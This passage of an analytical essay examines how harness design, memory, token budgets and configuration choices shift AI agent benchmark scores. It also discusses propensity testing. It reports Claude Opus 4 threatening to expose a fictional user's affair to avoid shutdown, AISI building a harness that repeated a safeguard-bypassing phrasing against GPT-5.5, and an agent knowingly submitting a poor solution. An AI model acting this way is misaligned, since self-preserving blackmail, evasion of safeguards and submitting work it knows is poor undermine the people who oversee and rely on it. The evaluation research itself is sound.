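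By November, the choice of column also affected which model came first. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter gives Standard harness scores of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% came from a provider adapter. Fable's 97.72% is almost certainly an adapter result too, because it is so far above its Standard score.

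| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

These two models show the same pattern as the invented models A and B. GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher best score, while Fable 5.2 has the higher worst score and the higher equally weighted average, 88.4 to 85.2. Which model is better at ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on how they are run.

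Fable's lead is more convincing than Astra's, however. The semi-private set has 55 games, so one game is worth 1.8 points. Fable leads the Standard column by nearly five games, while Astra leads the other column by little more than one. The adapter results are closer to a tie near the top of the scale than to a clear win for Astra.

### What each harness measures

The foundation still sees a use for the Standard harness. It gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available and that customers use them that way.

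The adapter gives better evidence of what the weights can do. It supplies no strategy, and everything it preserves came from the model's own earlier output or from the game. By the test that separates a masked ability from a faked one, the adapter uncovers an ability the model already has, whereas a replay of human moves would fake one. Discarding the reasoning seems to mask that ability, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The comparison with people also favors the adapter, since the human testers did not forget their plans after every move.

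But the Standard harness also measures how well a model writes what it will need later into its visible reply. Astra used its own compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. ARC Prize found these notes more precise than those of other models. Skill at writing them may account for some of Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard column. That skill matters to a company whose software keeps only visible text.

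The table could not include a column for Astra without a harness. Even software that carried nothing forward between moves would impose a very restrictive rule about memory. The model would see only the current grid and could learn nothing from its earlier moves, because running the weights does not change them. In this respect, the agent test supports the strong claim better than any single question does, because an assessor can ask for a probability without choosing a sampling rule, but a game of many moves has no score until somebody decides what the model remembers.

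The boundary between the model and the harness may also lie inside software that the assessor cannot inspect. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model could use its own tools behind the developer's interface, and predicts that the best ideas from independent harnesses will move there. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Testing a commercial model with "no harness" therefore means only that the tester added none.

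ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a richer harness that lets the model write and run code. Astra built tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, partly because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

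### Coding agents in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 could be a special case, since its official harness did not provide something that one company's models relied on. Coding benchmarks allow a broader check because many companies and volunteers have built harnesses for programming.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 faults from real software projects, in which the agent has to change the code so that it passes a series of tests. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. These are the differences between the best and worst of several harnesses, so two picked at random would usually be closer. Epoch AI considers the choice of harness the largest single influence on such scores.

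The interface through which an assessor connects to a model can affect the score as much as the harness does. Epoch AI mentions cases that resemble the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench, the customer-service test, between its own interface and the format that most providers accept.

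Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their claim that the harness often matters more than the model by running three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness could not compress a long history, retry a failed tool call or check the result. The improved one compressed the history and retried failures. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

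| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across harnesses, while the gap between the best and worst models in any one harness was only 2.5 to 5 points. A different model scored highest in each harness.

The improvement from minimal to full is fairly solid, since all three models improved at both steps. The evidence that the models' order changes is much weaker. Each score is based on 200 attempts, so Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness is a difference of one attempt. The standard error of each score could be as high as 3.5 points, larger than most of the gaps between models. The team also chose the models for their similar scores and designed the harnesses to differ, which partly explains the relative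 size of the model and harness effects.

The largest study of agents, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and compares harnesses built for a particular benchmark with a "generalist" harness that works on several. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist harness was usually cheaper.

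Some of these gaps were very large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite later results from the same leaderboard, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on the smaller SWE-bench with the specialised harness and 34% with the generalist one. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points in each harness. Anyone who saw only one score would have been badly misled about how well either model repairs software, but the comparison between the models did not depend on the harness, which is the exception Lewontin allowed.

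On Online Mind2Web, a test of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues report that running GPT-5 in SeeAct on this test cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, with accuracy only two points apart. They attribute the ninefold difference in cost to the harness, but some of it may come from the different models and their prices.

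Some interference between the harness and the benchmark was visible in the logs but not in the scores. AssistantBench, another test of web tasks, tells the agent to return a blank answer if it cannot find the information, but the harness told the agent to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes responded by explaining why they had no answer. The grader counted these explanations as wrong answers, so the contradictory instructions lowered the score.

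### How often the harness makes little difference

Other comparisons found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Naman Vats and Oleg Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Eight points is four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

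The amount of work did change, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. In OpenHands-SDK, for example, runs often failed at verification or reached the turn limit, while in OpenCode they often sat idle until time ran out. The choice of harness hardly affects whether the agent finishes the job here, but it may matter more than anything else to someone paying for the tokens.

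*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses, running each combination once on each of 274 office and programming tasks. Nine of the models averaged 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. The researchers traced some of the model's failures to choosing the wrong tools and to not resuming the work after recovering from an error.

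No harness was best for every model, but the ranking of models was fairly stable at the top. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses and a close second in the other. The middle was less stable, with Kimi-K3 ninth of ten in Claude Code but tied for third in OpenCode.

Yao and colleagues also asked how much a user would gain by picking the best harness for each model instead of one harness for all. They chose the harnesses on some of the tasks and measured the effect on others. The average score changed by at most 0.14 points, and the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. Much of the apparent match between particular models and harnesses may therefore be noise, or may apply only to the tasks used to find it. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, although the tendency was weaker for tasks completed in full.

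The best-known case in which changing the harness made no difference comes from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR normally uses its own two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe asks the model for advice, generates several possible actions, has the model rate them and carries out the best. Critics suspected that commercial coding products would do much better than these harnesses.

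METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither harness significantly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests it may have been slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials with other models had not shown a major improvement either.

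Judging from the transcripts, Claude Code and Codex may have gained so little, despite all the engineering behind them, because their developers design them mainly for people who check on the work as it proceeds, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wished, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

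METR's result does not mean that any harness would have done equally well, because METR compared each commercial product with whichever of two harnesses had worked better for its model in preliminary measurements. These were ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The 9.5-point change that Zhang, Xu and colleagues report on SWE-bench Pro was a gain from moving Opus 4.5 from the benchmark's standard harness to Claude Code. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and the rival harness both differed, so the same model can gain nothing from Claude Code in one comparison and 9.5 points in another.

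These studies suggest that capable models often perform about equally well in any harness that gives them adequate tools and keeps the information they need. The harness tends to have a large effect when it leaves out something important, as the official ARC-AGI-3 software did, or when the model cannot operate its tools, as with Qwen3.8-27B in Goose. It is hard to tell in advance whether a test will be affected this way, and a low score alone does not show whether it was.

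### How long the agent may continue

Even with one harness, an assessor has to set a budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the budget's effect by having agents attack two simulated computer networks. The attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system takes seven. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

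Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Within the range tested, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget,

performance ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(tokens),

so that each tenfold increase added about the same amount. There was no sign of levelling off, and AISI thinks that recent models would probably have continued to improve beyond 100 million. The assessor needs no special skill to obtain this improvement, only a willingness to pay for it.

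When METR was unsure whether Claude Code had enough tokens, it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. If AISI's line and its largest gain had applied, the fourfold increase would have improved performance by about 36%. METR suspects that its agents sometimes gave up early, and more tokens can't help an agent that has already submitted its answer.

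The benefit of extra computing also depends on the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that, according to AISI, extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack, and hardly helps when feedback is missing or late. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks whatever the agent's skill, and its failures on them are weak evidence of what the same weights could do with a larger budget.

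The budget affects comparisons as well as individual scores. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On other cyber tasks, AISI found that newer models continued to gain from larger budgets, while older ones gained less. The measured gap between an old model and a new one can therefore grow with the budget, even if their ranking stays the same. If a model's performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the best score it can reach remains unknown.

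## Choosing a standard configuration

Evaluators could avoid many of these disagreements by settling on one configuration, but the scores would depend heavily on which one they chose. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a test of coding agents that held the prompt, budget, workspace and grader fixed. Changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.4 points from changing the model. A common proposal is to use a minimal harness, in the hope that it adds as little as possible to what the model does.

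### What "minimal" could mean

A "minimal" harness can mean one with the fewest components, the fewest instructions, the least knowledge of the task, or the smallest departure from the conditions in which the developer trained the model. Engineers use the word loosely. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts from a 49-line harness with a few sentences of instructions and one tool, a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). It has no compaction, which is a way of shortening a long history. The "minimum viable harness" in *Harness Engineering* (2026) takes about 90 lines and includes four tools and compaction. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model keep notes but gives it no shell.

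An experiment by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, shows that these meanings can conflict. They ran four models in one harness, first with eight tools for reading, editing and searching files, fetching web pages and running shell commands, and then with the shell as the only way to act on files. The shell-only version has fewer components, needs fewer tool descriptions and contains less that is specific to programming. These are the success rates on two sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1:

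| | SWE-bench, eight tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, eight tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

When given only a shell, the smallest model kept calling tools it had learned to use in training but no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call, and its average run fell from 71 turns to 15. The harness with more tools was closer to this model's training. The largest Nemotron model did better with only the shell on both benchmarks, and it cost 53% less to run on one and 30% less on the other.

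Mistral's model lost 23 points on one benchmark and gained 7 on the other. About a third of its shell-only runs on SWE-bench ended before it edited a file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with all eight tools. With the tools, it leads Nemotron-3 550B on that benchmark by 2.8 points, which could be chance. With only the shell, it trails by 24 points, too large a gap to be chance. An assessor could defend either harness as the minimal one, so requiring a minimal harness does not settle which model is better.

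Removing still more components can make a strong model look weak. Fan and colleagues also switched off the software that shortens old history, so a run ended when it filled the model's context window. With a window of 64,000 tokens, Nemotron-3 120B beat the 550B model on SWE-bench by 34.0% to 29.4%. When any of four methods was used to shorten the history, the 550B model scored 18 to 22 points higher than the 120B model.

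### A bare interface for every model

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the best argument for giving every model the same simple interface. It separates the question of which model contributes more under a fixed harness from that of which agent product works best. Similarly, engineers compare two wings in a wind tunnel rather than on different aircraft in different weather. The tunnel does not reproduce real flight, but it isolates the effect of the wing.

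Several standard scaffolds exist for language models. For programming, Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a shell and little else, and Terminal-Bench provides Terminus, whose only tool is a terminal. ARC Prize has its Standard harness. Its *Official Testing Policy* describes the aim as giving every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. Tools such as code execution stay off unless a model's published settings enable them.

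Even a bare interface needs a memory rule and a budget, just as a wind tunnel test needs an air speed. A wing that is better at low speed may be worse near the speed of sound, so the engineer learns how the wings compare only at the speed tested. ARC Prize's policy, for example, caps a run at $10,000, but every run of GPT-6 Astra described earlier cost more than that.

### Is a shared interface neutral?

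Developers train models with particular tools and memory formats, so the same interface may match one model's training but not another's. The same tool definition may not even work on every service. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI restricts the characters in a tool's name, while Google's Gemini rejects a keyword that other services accept in tool definitions. A designer must either limit every tool to what all the services accept or write a separate definition for each service.

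The harness also needs a rule for handling faulty tool calls. If a model writes a stray comma, a strict harness records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), mini-SWE-agent avoids structured tool calls and runs whatever shell command the model writes as text. This removes one source of unfairness but may be unfair to models trained largely on structured calls.

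Small differences in how a harness presents its tools can greatly change a model's success rate. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for a model with no training on the test tasks, which included heating and cleaning objects. The model succeeded 3.3% of the time with one version of the tool definitions and 16.5% with another.

More direct evidence comes from running models in their own makers' harnesses and in others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. A better harness alone doesn't explain the gap, because GLM-5.1, made by neither company, scored about the same in both (78.5% in Claude Code and 78.1% in Codex). But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes, an independent harness, rather than in Codex.

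Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, tested six models in six harnesses, including their own product, EvoX. Claude Code scored highest of the six harnesses with Anthropic's Opus 5 (74.8%), and Codex scored highest with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (80.2%), though its lead over EvoX was about two tasks. It is more telling that Codex came first with its own maker's model but last when they pooled the results of all six models. Pi, an independent harness with a deliberately simple loop, came within 0.3 points of the top pooled score, so a simple harness need not be a handicap.

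Models do not always do better in their own harness. On the 274 general tasks that Yao and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in Codex, sixth out of seven harnesses, and 73.1 in an independent one called OpenClaw. On their 26 tasks with images or other media, it did best in Codex, by a narrow margin. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, compared a shared harness with each model's own on 20 pairings of model and task. The shared harness scored higher in 11 pairings and the model's own in 9. The difference exceeded the test's margin of error in 11 of the 20, sometimes in favour of the shared harness and sometimes in favour of the model's own. On one task, both GPT models did far better in Codex, while the Claude models and Kimi scored about the same in both harnesses.

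A shared interface therefore seems to be roughly neutral for some models and tasks and badly biased for others. The assessor can tell which case applies only by running at least some of the models in another harness, which gives up the simplicity that made a single interface attractive.

### The developer's own set-up

An assessor could instead use the set-up the developer recommends. The developer knows which tools and memory format the model learned with, and an outsider who ignores this may measure only the mismatch between the model and the set-up. In its guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' abilities to include at least a baseline run in Codex, rather than rely only on a stripped-down interface. This is a modest request, because OpenAI calls Codex a common floor and evaluators can still look for a better set-up.

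A company's own agent product is sometimes a poor guide to what its model can do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It averaged 4.6 in plain Codex, OpenAI's own product, and 21.1 in a version of VISTA, a harness that other researchers had designed for visual games. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it averaged 44.3, as in the same version of VISTA, where it averaged 43.3.

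If each model runs in its own maker's harness, the difference between two models' scores also reflects how well each maker built its harness. A company can raise its model's score by improving the harness without changing the weights. Customers may want exactly this combined score, but it is a poor measure of the weights.

OpenAI also suggests Codex as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different makers. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect and run it, which is an advantage in a standard. But it is not neutral, because Opus 4.8 scored 22.5 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code. A leaderboard that ran every model in Codex would attribute that loss to Anthropic's model rather than the harness.

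### The strongest performance anyone can afford

Elicitation means trying hard to find the best configuration for each model, which reduces the risk of missing an ability. OpenAI considers a harness built for each task and system ideal for elicitation, but impractical at present. Evaluators sometimes build one. When AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a way of phrasing requests that bypassed them, then used Codex to build a harness that applied this phrasing throughout a long interaction. Testing with a standard harness would have revealed little about what an attacker using this method could achieve.

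The trouble is that "strongest" depends on how much the assessor spends and how skilled the assessor is. A laboratory that gives its own model a month of tuning and a rival's an afternoon will find that its own is better. Even equal effort can mislead, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose ten harnesses all have a true success rate of 60% and an assessor tries each on 100 tasks. If the errors are independent, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the best of the ten will average about

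60 + 1.54 × 4.9 = 67.5%,

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

Assessors also have to decide whether a change counts as a better harness or as another attempt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested different ways of using the same number of rounds with three models on Terminal-Bench, without access to the benchmark's tests. Revising the harness between rounds gave an average score of 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% from a single attempt with the original harness, despite using more compute. Making five independent attempts and letting the model pick the best gave 72.3%. Reporting only the most elaborate harness would therefore have understated what the models could do.

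### Several configurations side by side

An assessor who cannot justify one configuration can report results from several. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend either of two protocols for comparing agents. In a locked-harness protocol, every model runs in one specified harness, and the ranking applies only to that harness. In a factorial protocol, the assessor runs every model in every harness and reports how much of the variation in results comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. The smallest such design has two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, grading and stopping rules held constant. Under either protocol, they want a published "Harness Card" covering the running environment, tools, memory, control of steps and retries, logging, checks and permissions.

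The factorial protocol comes closest to Lewontin's full record of outcomes, and ARC Prize's two labelled columns are a small example of it. A reader can see whether the order of two models depends on the harness. But someone still has to choose the harnesses, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a team from choosing ones that favour its model. They also note that there is no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are. This matters because any ranking would look stable across five near-copies of one harness.

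Counts of reversals need care too. In their own three-by-three grid of models and harnesses, Zhang, Xu and colleagues made nine comparisons, each between two models and two harnesses, and the order of the models reversed in six. Six is the maximum, because any two models must rank in the same order under at least two of the three harnesses. But if the models were equally good and chance alone decided their order, it would reverse between any two harnesses half the time, giving 4.5 reversals on average.

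Testing in several harnesses also multiplies the cost. Zhang, Sun and colleagues planned 4,752 runs to cover 132 tasks, six models and six harnesses, with one representative result for each combination. Of the 792 pairs of task and model, 691 had a valid result in all six harnesses. A small laboratory testing one model on one benchmark could not do this, and a hard agent task may cost thousands of times as much as a multiple-choice question.

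### The product as people use it

For someone choosing software, the natural unit of comparison is the product with its own prompts, tools and default settings. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* compares harnesses as shipped, because that is what people install. Its results therefore don't depend on a laboratory setup that customers will never see.

However, the same weights can appear in many products. On Yao and colleagues' tasks with images and other media, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. A gap of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 26 tasks. "Kimi-K3 as deployed" can therefore refer to several configurations, so this candidate can supply a standard for products but not for weights. A company can also change its product at any time, and earlier scores then apply to a version that is no longer on sale.

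Even a fair comparison of products requires changing them somewhat. Zhang, Sun and colleagues observe that two harnesses with the same model name and nominal settings may send different requests to the model's provider. They therefore passed the requests through shared software that enforced matching reasoning settings and output limits, while leaving each harness's prompts, tools and memory alone. As a result, the tested products are not quite what a customer would run.

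### Which configurations should count

Every candidate standard needs a rule about what is allowed, if only to exclude a harness that contains the answers. François Chollet of ARC Prize proposed one in response to OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, his rule bars any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. It allows general-purpose settings that the developer did not create for the benchmark and that every customer of the service can use.

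This settles the clearest cases. It rules out a replay of human moves and the Duke team's harness, and it allows retained reasoning and compaction because OpenAI built them for its products and sells them to everyone. It also prevents a developer from using a private setting for the test and selling something weaker.

Other cases require judgement. Taken literally, the ban on knowledge of the format would exclude ARC Prize's own harness, whose original prompt told the model that it was playing a game, so somebody has to decide how much the model may know at the start. It is also unclear whether the rule allows a general product such as Codex, which is neither a setting of the service nor an aid for one benchmark.

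The part about a feature's origin is hard to enforce. A company could design a new memory feature with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, release it to all customers and describe it as general. Identical software would then be allowed or barred depending on why someone wrote it, which outsiders cannot check. They could more easily check whether the feature also helps on unrelated tasks. In a test of this kind, *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.4, froze it, and then ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in it on tasks not used for tuning. Claude's score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, so the improvements did not depend on the tuning tasks or on GPT-5.4.

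A model may also write its own tools during the test. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments on ARC-AGI-3, the models wrote programs that compared successive pictures of the game or marked routes through it. These programs are as specific to the benchmark as anything the Duke team built. Allowing them seems reasonable because the tested model wrote them, but Chollet's wording does not distinguish between tools written by the model and tools written by people.

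The rule defines the set of permitted configurations, *C* in the earlier formulas, but does not select one. GPT-6 Astra's Standard and adapter scores, for example, both come from permitted configurations. Chollet accepts that companies will use different settings, and that this may create unequal conditions, as long as the settings and costs are published.

### Letting the model build the rest

Perhaps a standard configuration needs only a shell and somewhere to keep notes, because a capable model can write any other software it wants. On this view, the model chooses any further components instead of the assessor, and that choice is part of what the test measures. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) gives some support for the shell as a general tool. It found that agents with a shell outscored agents with a fixed set of tools on office tasks, by more on one benchmark than on another.

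Xu tested self-building most directly. Each of four models started with the 49-line harness and used it to attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks. Still running in that harness, the model then read the complete records and grades and rewrote the harness. After five such rounds, each with new tasks, Xu compared the final harness with the original and with a professionally built one (Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models) on unused tasks.

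| Average success rate | 49-line harness | Professional harness | Harness the model built |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% |

The first three models matched professional engineers, which is good evidence that strong models can supply their own harness. The original harness also did surprisingly well on five benchmarks not used in the rewriting. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it came within two points of Codex on four of them.

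On the fifth benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, the original harness scored 34% and Codex scored 93%. On 65 tasks, the run crashed because a search returned tens of millions of characters and the original harness passed all of them to the model. The harness Sol had built truncated long outputs, and with it Sol answered 57 of the 65 correctly. A model with a shell can limit a command's output itself, but it has to expect the long output in advance, because it can't retry after the crash. Testing Sol in the 49-line harness would have hidden most of its ability on this benchmark.

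The models repaired such faults between tests, not during them, and had hundreds of graded runs to learn from. An assessor who gives a model a bare shell and one task has not given it the same opportunity. The configuration therefore includes how much practice to allow, on which tasks and with what feedback. The practice tasks can affect the harness that results. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a harness that a model had developed on JavaScript, which needs no separate compiling step, had no check that a program compiles.

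When a model builds its own harness, its score also depends on how well it builds one. Luna's runs were growing longer because it had already deleted information it needed, including the customer's requests in tasks that involved a customer. Luna mistook the extra length for pointless repetition and cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Sol leads Luna by 9 points in the 49-line harness, by 5 in Codex and by 23 when each uses the harness it built. The 23-point gap plainly reflects more than skill at the tasks, though Luna went through the building process only once and another attempt might have gone better.

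Other results depend heavily on the kind of task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from a harness with only a shell, let models revise it on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, and used ten more tasks to choose among the revisions. On 34 new tasks, the average score stayed at 63.2%. They suggest that a shell and a basic prompt may be enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve. A gain of a few points could easily go undetected on 34 tasks, but there was no sign of a large one.

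On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, aids the model made for itself helped a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 in the plain version of VISTA, 59.3 when it could also keep a written memory, and 77.5 when it could write its own tools and instructions as well. The memory alone produced less than half of the gain. VISTA was already an engineered harness, so this experiment does not show that Opus would have done as well starting from a bare shell.

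Xu's experiment offers some support for a natural minimum, although a larger one than a shell. Within two rounds, all four models had added limits on output length and command run time, and a way to shorten old history. Since very different models added the same parts, a standard harness should probably include them. But the models built those parts differently, so agreeing on the list still leaves many possible configurations. The GPT models deleted old messages, the GLM models trimmed long tool outputs, and the finished harnesses ranged from 221 to 1,086 lines.

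Naming the starting harness also doesn't fully describe a test in which the model can change the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes recording what the developer released, what the model could change, what was in place at the start, what changed during the run and what was in place at the end. With such a record, two models that started with the same 49-line harness would be correctly counted as finishing in different configurations.

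### Comparing the candidates

None of the five candidates is best on every criterion, and the weights do not determine which criterion should matter most.

| Candidate | Same conditions for every model? | Risk of hiding an ability | Who can tilt the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare shared interface | Yes, though it may suit some models better | High if it drops needed memory or uses unfamiliar tools | Whoever designs the interface | Low |
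| Developer's own set-up | No | Usually lower, but outsiders sometimes do better | The developer | Low |
| Strongest affordable elicitation | Only if effort and attempts match | Lowest | Whoever spends the most on one model | High, with no natural limit |
| Several configurations together | Yes, within each harness | Low if at least one suits each model | Whoever picks the harnesses | Grows with models times harnesses |
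| Product as deployed | No | Depends on the product | The company that makes the product | Low |

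## Testing how a model tends to behave

Choosing a configuration is harder when testing how a model tends to behave than when testing what it can do. These tendencies, called propensities, include refusing dangerous requests, flattering users and breaking rules to finish a task. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave.

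OpenAI's 2026 guidance for outside evaluators matches kinds of harness to claims about ability, safeguards and comparisons between models. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how to evaluate propensity (how a model tends to behave), and adds that a harness that supports longer work may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear.

### Why there is no best effort

An assessor testing whether a model can write a working program can look for the set-up in which it does best, and a single success is good evidence if the work is the model's own. There is no comparable set-up for testing whether a model tends to be honest. A system prompt that demands strict honesty may bring out the model's best conduct, but it doesn't show how the model behaves without that instruction. The model may behave at its worst when a prompt asks for lies, yet a lie told on request is weak evidence that the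 model is dishonest.

Which figure matters depends partly on who will choose the configuration. If ordinary users choose it, the average over their choices predicts how much harm to expect. If an attacker can choose it, or if one rare failure would be disastrous, the worst case matters more. The two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an assessor measures how often two models take a harmful action, with these invented results:

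| | Ordinary use (99% of runs) | Very long agent runs (1% of runs) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Model Y | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% | 20% |

A company that allows an average rate of harmful actions of at most 0.4% would approve Y and reject X, while one that allows at most 1% in any set-up would do the opposite. In a million runs, X would take 5,000 harmful actions and Y about 3,000, but 2,000 of Y's would come from the 10,000 long runs. If the share of long runs rose to just over 2%, the two averages would be equal, although neither model had changed.

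A determined researcher looking for the worst case can put the bad behaviour into the prompt, a problem like that of the harness with the answer key. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 dispute over this. Anthropic had given models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that the team kept closing off the harmless ways out that models found. When a model wrote to the chief executive, for example, the team added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane.

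Critics said that such tests steer models towards behaviour that makes headlines, and AISI objected in a report to the use of anecdotes and the lack of control conditions. Lynch replied that the purpose was to show people what the risks look like. The experiment shows that the behaviour can occur in the worst case, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. A prompt that leaves the model only one way out also partly dictates its answer. Anthropic labelled its later work more clearly, describing a summer 2026 study as a record of what it found when it actively looked for misconduct under controlled conditions.

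### Whose behaviour the test measures

Behavior, unlike the correct answer to a sum, depends on who is speaking, and a model's weights can produce text for many speakers, including a burglar in a story or the user in a chat. When people say that a chat model refuses a request, they usually mean that it writes a refusal in the assistant's turn.

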